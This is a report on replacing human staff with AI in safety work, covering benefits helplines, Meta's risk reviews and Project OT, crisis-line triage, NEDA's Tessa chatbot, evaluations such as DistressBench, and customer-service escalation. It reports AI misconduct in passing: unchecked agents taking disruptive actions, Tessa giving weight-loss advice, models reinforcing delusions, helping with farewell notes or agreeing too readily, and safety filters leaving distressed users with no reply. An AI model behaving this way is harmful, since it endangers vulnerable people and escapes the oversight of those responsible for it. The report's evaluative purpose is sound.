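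| Arrange emergency payments for people without food or heating | AI collects the details and a payments officer decides that day | How long the money takes to arrive |
| Notice that a relative may be controlling a claimant's money | A safeguarding officer follows up calls that the AI flags | The AI's flags against advisers' past referrals |
| Stop a suspension of benefits that rests on an obvious mistake | A senior caseworker with power to restore payments | Decisions on a set of past cases |
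| Report that many claimants have received the same wrong letter | AI groups complaints by subject and an analyst reads the totals daily | Whether the system would have caught last year's errors |

The list already changes the plan by adding a duty team, which the original proposal did not include. The team also has to cope with the morning after a failed payment run, since HSE warns against staffing only for normal operation. The AI will probably do better with the wrong letters than the advisers did, because it would take every call, while each adviser hears only a few of the complaints.

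The agency then has the AI listen silently to advisers' calls and record what it would do. Reviewers judge the cases where the AI and the adviser disagree, without knowing which decision came from the AI. They also check a sample of calls in which neither found any danger, in case both missed something.

A silent AI hears only the answers to an adviser's questions, so this part of the trial can't show whether it would ask good questions itself. The agency therefore also lets the AI take the calls that nobody answers, after testing it with actors. This also reduces the harm from the delay. If the AI does detect 90% of dangers, using advisers alone for nine weeks would miss about 44 people the AI would have found. Having the AI take the unanswered calls reduces that number to about six.

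The advisers take roughly nine weeks to answer 30,000 calls, of which about 60 will be urgent. A trial of a few hundred calls might contain no urgent ones. If the AI detects the danger in 56 of the 60 urgent calls, its true detection rate probably lies between 84% and 97%, which is better than the advisers' 80%. If it detects 50, the range is about 72% to 91%, and the agency cannot yet tell whether the AI or the advisers are better.

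Before the trial begins, the director writes down what result would justify replacement and what result would reverse it. About 50 people in urgent danger ring each month. If the AI alone misses more than ten of them, it is doing worse than an adviser would on the same calls, and the agency would find more of these people by bringing advisers back and leaving only the overflow to the AI. More than ten misses in a month therefore triggers reversal. An AI that still detected 90% of dangers would exceed that limit by chance only about once in a hundred months. Reviewers won't find every miss, so the agency should set the limit lower.

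The trigger only works if advisers can come back, so the agency moves them to other casework for the first year and keeps their training up to date. HSE recommends planned reviews because the effects of a reorganisation may take six months to a year to appear. The director uses these reviews to decide when the agency can safely release the advisers.

### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has automated work in which safety was the explicit task. Before the company launched a new feature, reviewers considered whether it might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread false information. According to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, an NPR report published by WBHM, the company was planning in spring 2025 to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in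 most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements it had to meet. People would review a project if it involved new risks or the team asked for more advice.

Meta disputed that account. It said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, although the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data. The system then applies those rules and refers anything the rules do not cover to a person.

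Even good rules depend on what the product team puts in the questionnaire. If the team has not noticed a risk, its answers may not reveal it, but an independent reviewer might ask a question that is not on the form. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most engineers are not privacy experts and that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

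There is also a serious case for the change. Meta reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*, so its experts cannot spend long on each one. In the company's own account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) says experts used to spend hours gathering information before a review could start, and that AI can now find problems while engineers are still writing the code. Human review was also unreliable. A former employee told NPR that scrutiny after a launch regularly found issues Meta should have taken more seriously.

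By October 2025 Meta was cutting more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes an internal memo by Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for products, saying that automation had made compliance "more accurate and reliable". The blog notes that the quoted passages do not mention AI. In Protti's 2026 account, AI does the first pass in most cases and experts check its accuracy. This use of AI supplements the reviewers only if the experts check every case, not just a sample.

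Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is answerable for at least part of this. Under a 2019 privacy settlement, the company must document a review of every new or modified product, and Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a fact sheet from the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator. But those duties concern privacy, and the reviewers also considered other harms.

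Protti reports that reviews are faster and more consistent, but gives no figures comparing how many serious risks the AI and human reviewers find or miss. Meta could produce these figures by giving the AI the original proposals for features that later caused harm, mixed with proposals for harmless ones, and comparing its findings with those of the people who reviewed the proposals at the time.

Such a test would leave out employees' ability to resist a decision or become whistleblowers. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), an analysis for the campaign group EPIC, argues that automation removes employees who might do either. An AI may find every risk and still do nothing when an executive ignores its report. If Meta wants to replace this function as well, it needs another way for warnings to reach its board or a regulator.

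### Project OT

In January 2026 Meta's leaders began to plan a much larger change, called Project OT (Organisation Transformation). *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on internal documents, describes the plan. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would supervise the agents. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with job losses in May and November.

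Meta told Reuters the project was about cutting costs, redesigning teams and moving people to priority work. It said the 60% figure came from scenarios for certain teams and that it had never meant to cut the whole company by that much. On 19 May, hours before the first cuts, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second round. The next day, Meta dismissed about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce.

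The agents had produced a great deal of code but fewer improvements that users could see. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, while new or improved features rose 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose 70%.

Code changes more than tripled while incidents rose to 1.4 times their earlier number, so there were fewer than half as many incidents per change. The number of incidents per new feature was almost the same as before. These figures do not prove that the agents wrote more dangerous code than people. But people still had to deal with the larger total, and anyone planning to cut engineers because output had risen would have needed to count that work too.

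Some warnings came before the May cuts. Infrastructure teams reported signs of unreliability in March, and an internal post in April described unchecked agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". In June, hackers exploited Meta's new AI support bot to reach prominent Instagram accounts. Checking that people who ask for help with an account own it is a safety function of any support desk, though human agents sometimes fail at it too.

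Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course, so it would be wrong to call the reversal a safety decision. Employees were in revolt and investors were questioning the spending. In July Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not improved as quickly as expected, but he predicted benefits within three to six months. Parts of the plan survive, including small teams that work with AI. Meta was also preparing to have language models do most content and advertising review by the end of the year, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026).

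The revolt also shows why the benefits agency might struggle to draw up its list of functions. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* recounts that Meta had installed software on American employees' computers that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements to train its agents, and that many staff feared they were training their own replacements. The share of staff with a favourable view of the company fell from 74% to 55%. Advisers who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to explain the unrecorded parts of their work to the people planning the change. To get an honest list, the agency may first have to promise them another job or a good settlement.

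## Tacit triage on crisis lines

Even advisers who want to explain their work may not be able to describe all of it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could list the features they recognise it by. Polanyi thought that we rely on such details to see the whole without attending to them, and that attending to them can get in the way, as when a pianist starts watching their own fingers and may have to stop playing.

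In tacit triage, staff sort cases by urgency using cues that no script or category records. Suppose someone rings the benefits helpline to ask when a payment will arrive, and goes quiet for a long time after hearing the date. The adviser's screen has a category for payment questions but none for the silence. An experienced adviser may ask whether the caller is all right without quite knowing why. Some of this knowledge can't be put into words, but some is tacit only because nobody has tried to explain it. If advisers can explain that long silences worry them, the agency can add a question to the script.

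### What triage nurses listen for

Nurses who assess patients by telephone need such cues because they cannot see the patient. In *Tinkering and overruling the computer decision support system* (2020), 24 Dutch triage nurses listened to recordings of calls and explained how they had judged whether the caller might have a heart problem. They described listening for tone of voice and shortness of breath, and forming a mental picture of the caller. *The telephone nursing dialogue process*, a review of research on telephone nursing, reports that some nurses touch their own body where the caller feels pain while confirming the location with the caller.

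When the Dutch nurses' decision-support program disagreed with them, some accepted its recommendation, some overruled it and some passed the decision to a doctor. Others "tinkered" with the program until its recommendation matched their own. Tinkering keeps the nurse's judgment in the decision but hides it from anyone who later reads the record, because the record shows the nurse and the program in agreement. If the nurses were right, a manager who used those records to decide whether the program could work without them would overrate it.

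When health centres in Sweden moved some triage from the telephone to online forms and messages, nurses noticed how much they had relied on their hearing. Rydell, Jakobsson and Stjernswärd (2025) interviewed six of them for *Nurses’ experiences of text-based digital triage at primary healthcare centres in Sweden*. The nurses could no longer hear patients breathe, cough or sound frightened, which the researchers call the loss of the "clinical ear". Patients with blocked noses ticked "breathing difficulties". One nurse booked a same-day emergency appointment for a patient who had written about abdominal pain, but the patient did not reply until several days later. The change also helped the nurses, because patients could send photographs of rashes and wounds, and written messages left time to think or ask a colleague.

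These interviews show which cues nurses use, but not whether the cues lead to better decisions. A Danish study, *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, suggests that medical training, experience and careful listening do not ensure that staff recognise urgent cases. A panel of 24 physicians assessed 1,294 recorded calls to two out-of-hours services. Family doctors underestimated the urgency of 7.3% of their calls by a clinically relevant margin, compared with 6.1% for other physicians and 3.7% for nurses using decision-support software that prompted them to ask set questions. The nurses also sent significantly more callers to care they did not need. The study did not assign calls at random, so differences between the services may explain part of the gap.

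A quick impression can also lead staff to stop asking questions too soon. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* suggests that the Dutch call handlers who skipped most of the obligatory questions made a "rapid clinical scan" and then settled on an answer. Nurses who use the same program still differ in what they decide. *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses* (O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues, 2007) started from this variation and examined whether some nurses at NHS 24, Scotland's telephone health service, are more willing to take risks than others.

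### What monitors heard on crisis lines

The best-known American study in which researchers listened silently to crisis line calls covered 1,431 calls to a national network in 2003 and 2004. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) summarises its results. Helpers did not ask 50.5% of callers whether they were thinking about suicide. In 15.6% of calls, helpers fell below minimum standards, for example by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls, the helper told a suicidal caller to go ahead. In two others, the researchers started an emergency rescue because the helper had not.

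Some helpers who did not ask may have sensed from the conversation that there was no need, and some of them may have been right. But if a helper's impression that a caller is safe is wrong, the helper can only find out by asking.

Quality also varied greatly between centres in the same network, according to *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), which drew on 2,611 monitored calls to 14 centres. A decade later, monitors listened to calls at ten Californian hotlines. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* found that the share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% at one centre to 57% at another. The centres may have attracted different callers, but a centre that rarely asks about suicide will also find few people at risk. Hoffberg and colleagues note that responders at centres in the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline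 asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at non-member centres. Even at member centres, responders asked about past attempts in only 27% of calls.

Training improves this work, so at least part of the skill can be put into words. In a trial with 1,507 monitored calls, Lifeline centres introduced a course in suicide intervention in random order. Callers more often seemed less suicidal and more hopeful by the end of the call if their counsellor had taken the course. On the American line for military veterans, responders gave reasons for their rating of a caller's risk in 54% of cases. They mostly cited an intent to die or a lack of plans for the future, and scripted questions can cover both. Hoffberg and colleagues do not explain why responders gave no reasons in the other cases. The responders may have relied on something they could not express, or they may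 simply not have recorded their reasons.

A crisis counsellor can also act on what they notice. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake et al., 2016) examined 491 calls in which helpers had judged the caller to be at imminent risk. Helpers got the caller to take part in keeping themselves safe in 76.4% of these calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6%.

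Callers generally seem to benefit from calling. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, found nine studies of telephone lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. In a survey covered by Psychiatric News (2025), about 59% of suicidal callers to the Lifeline said they had not thought about killing themselves since. But few such studies have a control group, and people who call at their worst moment might have felt better later anyway. Hoffberg and colleagues rated the evidence as weak overall.

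Data on deaths would be stronger evidence. The Lifeline adopted the number 988 in July 2022. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) describes a study that compared suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 after the launch with the number predicted from earlier trends. There were 4,400 (11%) fewer deaths than projected, and 18% fewer in the states that used 988 most. Something else may have contributed, but the difference was larger where more people called, as one would expect if the line saved lives.

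### Whether AI can learn unwritten skill

The common argument that AI cannot do tacit triage because nobody can write down the rules is a good reason to keep human staff rather than use a program that follows rules. It is much weaker against a model that learns from examples, since such a model does not need written rules. Polanyi himself described how people learn this way. A medical student looking at chest X-rays at first sees little but ribs and blotches. After weeks of looking at more X-rays while an expert comments, the student begins to see signs of disease, although the expert never supplies a complete set of rules.

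AI has already learned some of this skill from the counsellors at Crisis Text Line and from the best agents in the customer-support study. It may also be able to learn to detect signs of risk in a caller's voice. Researchers have long noticed that suicidal people can sound hollow and toneless, and *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* describes an attempt to use machine learning to identify such changes in recordings of hotline calls.

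Transcripts leave out the breathing and tone of voice that nurses rely on, so an AI trained only on transcripts may not recognise when a caller sounds worse than their words suggest. This matters less on a text line, where human counsellors can't hear the person either.

Counsellors' mistakes are harder to fix. If a counsellor never asked about suicide, the transcript does not show whether the caller was suicidal, and a model trained to imitate the counsellor may learn not to ask. A model trained on counsellors' risk ratings will tend to miss the people they missed. To do better, developers could link old calls to later hospital admissions and deaths, which most counsellors never hear about. The model might then find warning signs that no counsellor knows. But such outcomes are rare, the records are private, and a caller who came to no harm may have been in great danger until the counsellor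 helped.

Nothing in principle prevents AI from learning tacit triage, but that doesn't show that a particular system has learned it. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, updated in 2026, of 11 studies, found that chatbots broadly agreed with experts when the risk was very high or very low but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between. That is a serious weakness in triage, because the callers at either extreme are the easiest to sort. However, most of these studies tested models older than those now in use.

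### The eating disorders helpline

In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, closed its helpline and replaced people who did a great deal of tacit triage with a chatbot. The helpline was more than 20 years old, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the helpline had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders.

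NEDA did not regard its helpline as a crisis line. In an email to volunteers, managers called the charity "a referral center and information provider". But contacts more than doubled after the pandemic began, and many came from people who were suicidal, suffering abuse or having a medical emergency. Katy Meta, a student volunteer, recalled a girl who said she was 11 and had just told her parents about her eating disorder. They had told her that they did not believe in eating disorders and that she should eat more. The girl was also suicidal. Helping her was outside the job as NEDA defined it, but a volunteer was there when she wrote.

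In March 2023 the paid staff formed a union. Four days after they notified NEDA that their vote had been certified, the charity told them it would eliminate their jobs and wind down the helpline. It planned to move to a chatbot called Tessa around 1 June. NEDA denied that the decision was related to the union. Lauren Smolar, a vice president, said the volunteers had no crisis training and that NEDA could not accept responsibility for crisis cases. Managers also pointed to rules on reporting self-harm and child abuse, which had increased the charity's legal risk and insurance premiums. The helpline was also badly overloaded. It could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and people who left messages waited 6 to 11 days for an answer.

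NEDA had good reason to think its existing helpline was unsafe, since a suicidal child should not have to wait a week for a reply from an untrained volunteer. But Tessa was not trained to handle crises either, so NEDA expected people in crisis to contact 988. That works for people who know they are in crisis, but someone who thinks they have a question about food may never call a suicide line. A volunteer on the old helpline had at least a chance of noticing that something more was wrong.

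Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University, and colleagues had developed Tessa with money from NEDA, mainly for the roughly 80% of people with eating disorders who never get treatment. It led users through a several-week course on body image. In a trial with college students, those who used Tessa became less worried about their weight and shape than a control group, and the difference remained after six months. Fitzsimmons-Craft told the reporter that Tessa, perhaps unlike the helpline, was not "an open-ended tool for you to talk to".

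The researchers had also published a study of Tessa's mistakes. When Tessa invited users to set a healthy eating goal, one replied with a goal that was itself a symptom of an eating disorder, and Tessa congratulated them. The researchers fixed some of these problems and thought more examples of troubling replies could help fix the rest. Anyone at NEDA who read the study would have known that Tessa might miss the signs the volunteers were listening for.

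At the end of May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and posted the results online. The chatbot had given her advice on losing weight, including counting calories, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew Tessa within about a day, and an official told WHYY that it was being "updated".

Several independent mistakes led to this outcome. Researchers had tested Tessa for preventing eating disorders, but NEDA offered it to people looking for a helpline. The trial showed that Tessa could ease students' worries about their bodies, but did not test whether it could recognise a suicidal child or get her to someone who could help. Even if the chatbot had worked exactly as designed, NEDA would have had no evidence that it could do the volunteers' work.

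The software had also changed since the trial. Fitzsimmons-Craft had said that Tessa "can't go off the rails", because it could give only answers that people had written in advance. But Cass, the company that ran it, had since added a feature that used generative AI to write new ones. Cass's chief executive said its contract with NEDA covered the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity and that it would not have agreed. Either way, NEDA was relying on evidence about a program that users were no longer getting. An unannounced change like this could undermine even a tool that researchers had tested for the right purpose, unless the buyer insists on hearing about changes and testing them.

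NEDA had already closed its helpline when it withdrew Tessa, so it could not send users back to the volunteers. If both had been running, the bad advice would still have been harmful, but NEDA could have restored the old service within hours by turning off the chatbot. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer who had tried Tessa and got irrelevant links, had asked why NEDA could not keep both and have the chatbot screen users around the clock, sending them to a crisis line if necessary.

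### How current models respond to people in distress

As designed, Tessa could not hold an open-ended conversation. Current language models can, and researchers have tested many of them on simulated crises.

In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Scientific Reports, 2025), Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski sent 29 chatbots a fixed series of messages, based on a standard clinical scale, that expressed increasing suicidal risk. According to Scienceline, 24 of the chatbots were mental health products and five were general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers rated none of the chatbots' responses adequate, 15 marginal and 14 inadequate. Their criteria were strict, and the fixed messages could not adapt to the chatbots' replies. But many chatbots failed to provide emergency contact information, which is a serious fault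 even by looser criteria, and one that a developer could fix without making the model any better at recognising distress.

Models have since improved a great deal. In August 2026 Transluce, an American nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. The test simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. The recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support significantly more often than earlier ones did. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for several older models.

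The remaining failures often occurred when a user asked for help with a task. Recent models would still write stories about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and they occasionally helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) quotes Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann: "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task". Tacit triage solves a very similar problem on a helpline, when someone asks for an ordinary service and the danger is apparent only from the circumstances.

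Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes similar results from Mpathic, a Seattle company. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, to test six major models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the signs of risk were subtle or emerged gradually.

### DistressBench

Noticing distress is of little use unless it leads to action. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test that the data company Scale AI published in October, measured both. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages for 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also settled on a list of things a good reply should do, such as naming a particular crisis service or helping to calm the person. The lists contained 6,901 items in all. AI models drafted most of the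 lists, but clinicians rewrote 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 more. Three AI judges then marked the replies of 25 leading models, and agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

The best model earned 88.4% of the marks and the median model 71.4%. Nearly all the models avoided harmful content and moralising, but they were worse at tasks that required them to do something. The median model earned 46% of the marks for calming a person down and 70.3% for directing people to practical help. The models did not do appreciably better when the user was already acting on suicidal thoughts than when the user was only having them.

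Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model had met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these, the model missed at least one step that clinicians wanted it to take to connect the person with help. The rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst.

The models usually offered some help even in the third of cases where they noticed distress but missed a step. The researchers checked 200 of these conversations. In 94.5%, the model had offered some route to human help, and in 77% it had named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% contained no route at all, which is about 2% of all the conversations in which the model had fully recognised the crisis. In another 12.5%, the model had mentioned a route earlier but left it out of its final reply. Most of the failures were therefore incomplete or generic advice. That can still matter,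 since someone who has already said they will not ring a hotline gains little from hearing its number again.

Models do not seem to fail because they are incapable of better replies. When researchers asked models to compare their own reply with one that met a criterion theirs had failed, the models generally preferred their own. But when told the criterion, they could usually tell which reply satisfied it. This suggests that a helpline could get better replies by giving a model detailed instructions, though it would have to check the results, because models that tried to correct their replies succeeded only about half the time.

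The test cannot show whether AI is better or worse than a crisis line. The clinicians' example replies scored 98.7%, but they wrote them with the marking criteria in front of them and no caller waiting. Nobody has tested ordinary counsellors on the same 718 conversations, and the counsellors whom researchers monitored in 2003 would have lost many marks for never asking about suicide. The marking also favours long replies. The top AI model's typical reply was 747 words long, which someone in acute distress may not read.

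A model sometimes returned no text because a safety filter had blocked its answer, a fault that would be alarming on a real crisis line. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Someone would almost certainly notice if a human service hung up on a third of its agitated callers, but a test that counts only harmful answers will record each missing reply as a success.

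The longer DistressBench conversations usually have three messages, far fewer than many people exchange with a chatbot. In a separate exercise, testers tried to make a small Google model fail in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to agree with them too readily. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, this result doesn't show how often ordinary users would have the same experience.

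### A person chosen in advance

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, which began to reach users in May, that lets ChatGPT alert someone the user has chosen. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the system detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out to them directly. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation. If they share the concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason without quoting the conversation. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour and presents the feature as an addition to crisis services.

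The reviewers must approve each message before it goes out, which protects users against false alarms. But if the detector misses a user's danger, the reviewers never see the conversation and can't help. An hour is also a long time in an emergency, and a crisis counsellor can call an ambulance while the person is still on the line.

Trusted Contact also depends on users setting it up before they need it. In September, a reporter for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) asked a colleague to open a new account, and ChatGPT did not mention the feature. When they asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT at first said it might belong to another app. OpenAI said that the feature did not yet work with voice and that adoption had been good, but gave no numbers. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, so even a small share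 of them would be many people.

Experts who spoke to NPR had mixed views. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, said members had asked for something like it, so that they could choose a contact while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubted that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up, because people who are seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden.

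### Answer rates and referrals

A crisis line can recognise and refer only the people it answers. In May 2024, 988 answered 88% of calls nationally, according to Axios' *California's suicide hotline answer rate lags behind U.S. average* (2024), but the rate ranged from 66% in Illinois to 97% in Montana. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, found that call answer rates rose from July 2022 to September 2025, even though the number of calls grew by about 87%. The rates for texts and online chats fluctuated. In the 2025 fiscal year, 988 held its answer rates steady for calls and texts, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026).

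In March 2026, 988 received 15% more contacts than a year earlier and nearly 50% more than two years earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Some states have expanded their services considerably. In Alabama, the share of contacts answered within the state rose from 68% in July 2022 to 93% in June 2026, according to the Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026). These state figures understate how many people get through because, according to SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, contacts that a local centre does not answer in time go to a national backup, though its counsellors are less likely to know what help is available nearby.

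The unmet-need argument is therefore weaker for calls to 988 than it was for NEDA's messages, but some people still reach nobody. An invented example shows how much the answer rate matters. Suppose 1,000 people at high risk contact a crisis line in a year. The line answers 80% of them, its counsellors recognise the risk in 95% of those they answer, and they refer 95% of those they recognise to further help. The table compares this line with an AI that answers everyone and recognises the risk in 90% of cases. In the last two rows, the AI answers only the people the counsellors cannot answer.

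| Who answers | People answered | Risk recognised | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors | 800 | 760 | 722 |
| AI that refers 65% of those it recognises | 1,000 | 900 | 585 |
| AI that refers 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 810 |
| Counsellors, then AI that refers 65% | 1,000 | 940 | 839 |
| Counsellors, then AI that refers 90% | 1,000 | 940 | 884 |

Both versions of the AI recognise 140 more people than the counsellors do, so a test of recognition alone would favour replacement. But the weaker version refers 137 fewer people than the counsellors. To match them, the AI would have to refer just over 80% of the people it recognises. If the line hired enough counsellors to answer 90% of people instead of 80%, they would refer 812, as many as the better AI.

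The example assumes that counsellors recognise the risk in 95% of cases, which is generous given the monitoring studies. Responders at the better Californian centres asked about current suicidal thoughts in only 77% of calls, although asking is different from recognising the risk, and not all of those callers were at high risk. If counsellors recognised the risk in 77% of cases, they would refer 585 people, the same number as the weaker AI.

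The example may be less generous to the AI than it looks, because whether 65% is a realistic referral rate depends on what counts as a referral. In DistressBench, models took every step that the clinicians wanted in about 65% of the conversations they fully recognised, but offered some route to human help in about 98%. The AI in the example would refer 882 people and easily beat the counsellors if mentioning a hotline is enough, but would refer 585 if a referral requires a plan that suits the person. An organisation that compares an AI with its staff therefore has to define a referral before the trial and apply the same definition to both.

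A better comparison would count the people who get help. A caller who reaches a counsellor is already talking to someone who can calm them, make a plan with them and send an ambulance. Someone an AI refers to 988 still has to call and get through. If all 810 people the better AI refers called, and 988 answered 88% of them, 713 would speak to a counsellor. In practice some would not call, and the rest would join a queue that is growing by about 15% a year.

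## Escalation paths in customer service

The hand-over from an AI to a person is a weak point in customer service too. An AI may handle most inquiries well, but the company still has to get the remaining customers to someone who can help. A working escalation path has five parts: a trigger that starts the hand-over, a channel that connects the customer to a person, a receiver with the authority to act, the history of the case, and a time limit.

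### How each part can fail

Suppose that a mobile phone customer whose phone has lost its signal contacts the company's chatbot from a laptop, and mentions a text message about a new SIM card they did not order. A thief may have persuaded the company to move the number to another phone, and could now be receiving the security codes that the customer's bank sends by text. If the chatbot treats this as a coverage problem and suggests restarting the phone, it will not trigger a hand-over, and the later steps in the escalation path cannot help the customer.

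If the chatbot recognises the fraud but only gives a helpline number, the channel has failed, since the customer has no working phone. *SCOPE* (2026) turns companies' written policies into automatic checks on AI agents. It counts a reply as a hand-over if the reply transfers the customer to a person, opens a ticket for a human specialist, tells the customer that a person will contact them, or links directly to a live chat. A phone number, an email address or a general support page does not count, and neither would naming a crisis line, as models in DistressBench often did. The check covers only the AI's reply, so a company would also have to find out whether anyone picks up the ticket.

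Suppose the customer reaches a night agent, but only the fraud team can block a SIM card, and that team works from nine to five. The agent can apologise, but the thief keeps the number until morning. Even an agent with the authority to block the card may make a mistake without the case history. The customer has to explain the problem again and may mention only the lost signal this time, which leads the agent to look for a coverage fault.

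Without a time limit, the case may sit in a queue behind billing questions. Missing the limit should also trigger an action. For example, the company could automatically block the new SIM card if nobody has looked at the case within 15 minutes, since the block is easy to reverse if the suspicion was wrong.

One missing part can make the other four useless, so a company needs to test the whole path. Employees could pose as customers late at night and measure how long it takes for someone to block the card. Measuring how long the chatbot takes to transfer the chat would be much easier, but it would not show whether the customer was safe.

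### Containment and repeat contacts

Managers have a financial reason to limit transfers to human staff, because every transfer takes staff time and lowers the containment rate, which is the share of chats that end without a transfer. A high rate may mean that the AI solved most problems, but a chat also counts as contained when the customer gives up and closes the window.

Repeat contacts help distinguish contained cases that were solved from those that were not. Suppose two companies each receive 10,000 chats a month, and each company's AI contains 8,000 of them. Company A's AI solves 95% of its contained cases, and Company B's solves 75%. Within a week, 60% of the customers with unsolved problems come back, as do 5% of the others, who have new questions.

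| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 80% | 80% |
| Contained chats that solved the problem | 7,600 | 6,000 |
| Contained chats that did not | 400 | 2,000 |
| Customers who come back within a week | 620 | 1,500 |
| Repeat contacts as a share of contained chats | 8% | 19% |

A company can also use repeat contacts to estimate the share of problems it left unsolved. Let *r* be the share of all contained customers who come back, *a* the share who come back when their problem is unsolved, and *b* the share who come back when it is solved. The unsolved share is then (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). For Company B this gives (18.75 − 5) / (60 − 5), or 25%, which matches the actual share.

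The formula requires *a*, which falls when customers lose hope. If only 30% of Company B's unhappy customers come back, its repeat rate drops to about 11%. A manager who still assumed 60% would conclude that the AI had left 11% of problems unsolved, less than half the true figure. To measure *a*, the company has to contact a random sample of the customers who did not return and ask whether they got what they needed. It should also look for them in complaints, disputed payments and cancelled accounts.

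The containment rate, the share of chats that end without reaching a human agent, also depends on whether the company counts chats or customers. A customer who tries three times and then gives up adds three contained chats to the total. Klarna's 25% fall in repeat inquiries is therefore better evidence than the number of chats its assistant handled, but a follow-up survey of customers who did not contact the company again would make it stronger.

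A field experiment at Alibaba shows how useful it can be to track repeat contacts as well as satisfaction scores. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) compared chats handled entirely by people with chats handled by an AI agent, where people stepped in when needed. When the AI handed over a chat because a question was beyond its abilities, customers came back no more often than those served only by people, and gave similar ratings. When a monitoring program triggered the handover because it detected frustration or scepticism, the repeat contact rate rose by six percentage points and ratings fell by 0.93 points.

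Ratings fell almost as much, by 0.86 points, in chats that the AI finished without help. The paper attributes that fall to the AI's communication style, not to unsolved problems. Judged by ratings alone, these chats would have looked nearly as bad as those where customers became frustrated.

The result also suggests that frustration is a poor signal for handing a customer to a human agent, because by the time a program detects it, the conversation may be hard to rescue. The comparison cannot prove this, since customers who became frustrated may have had harder problems from the start. But a company that wants to hand customers over earlier needs to use a signal other than frustration.

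### When the customer asks for a person

The simplest trigger for escalation is a customer asking for a person. This requires no judgment from the AI, and customers often know things about their situation that the AI does not. But people who don't realise they are in danger will not ask. A phone customer, for example, may think a strange text message was a mistake.

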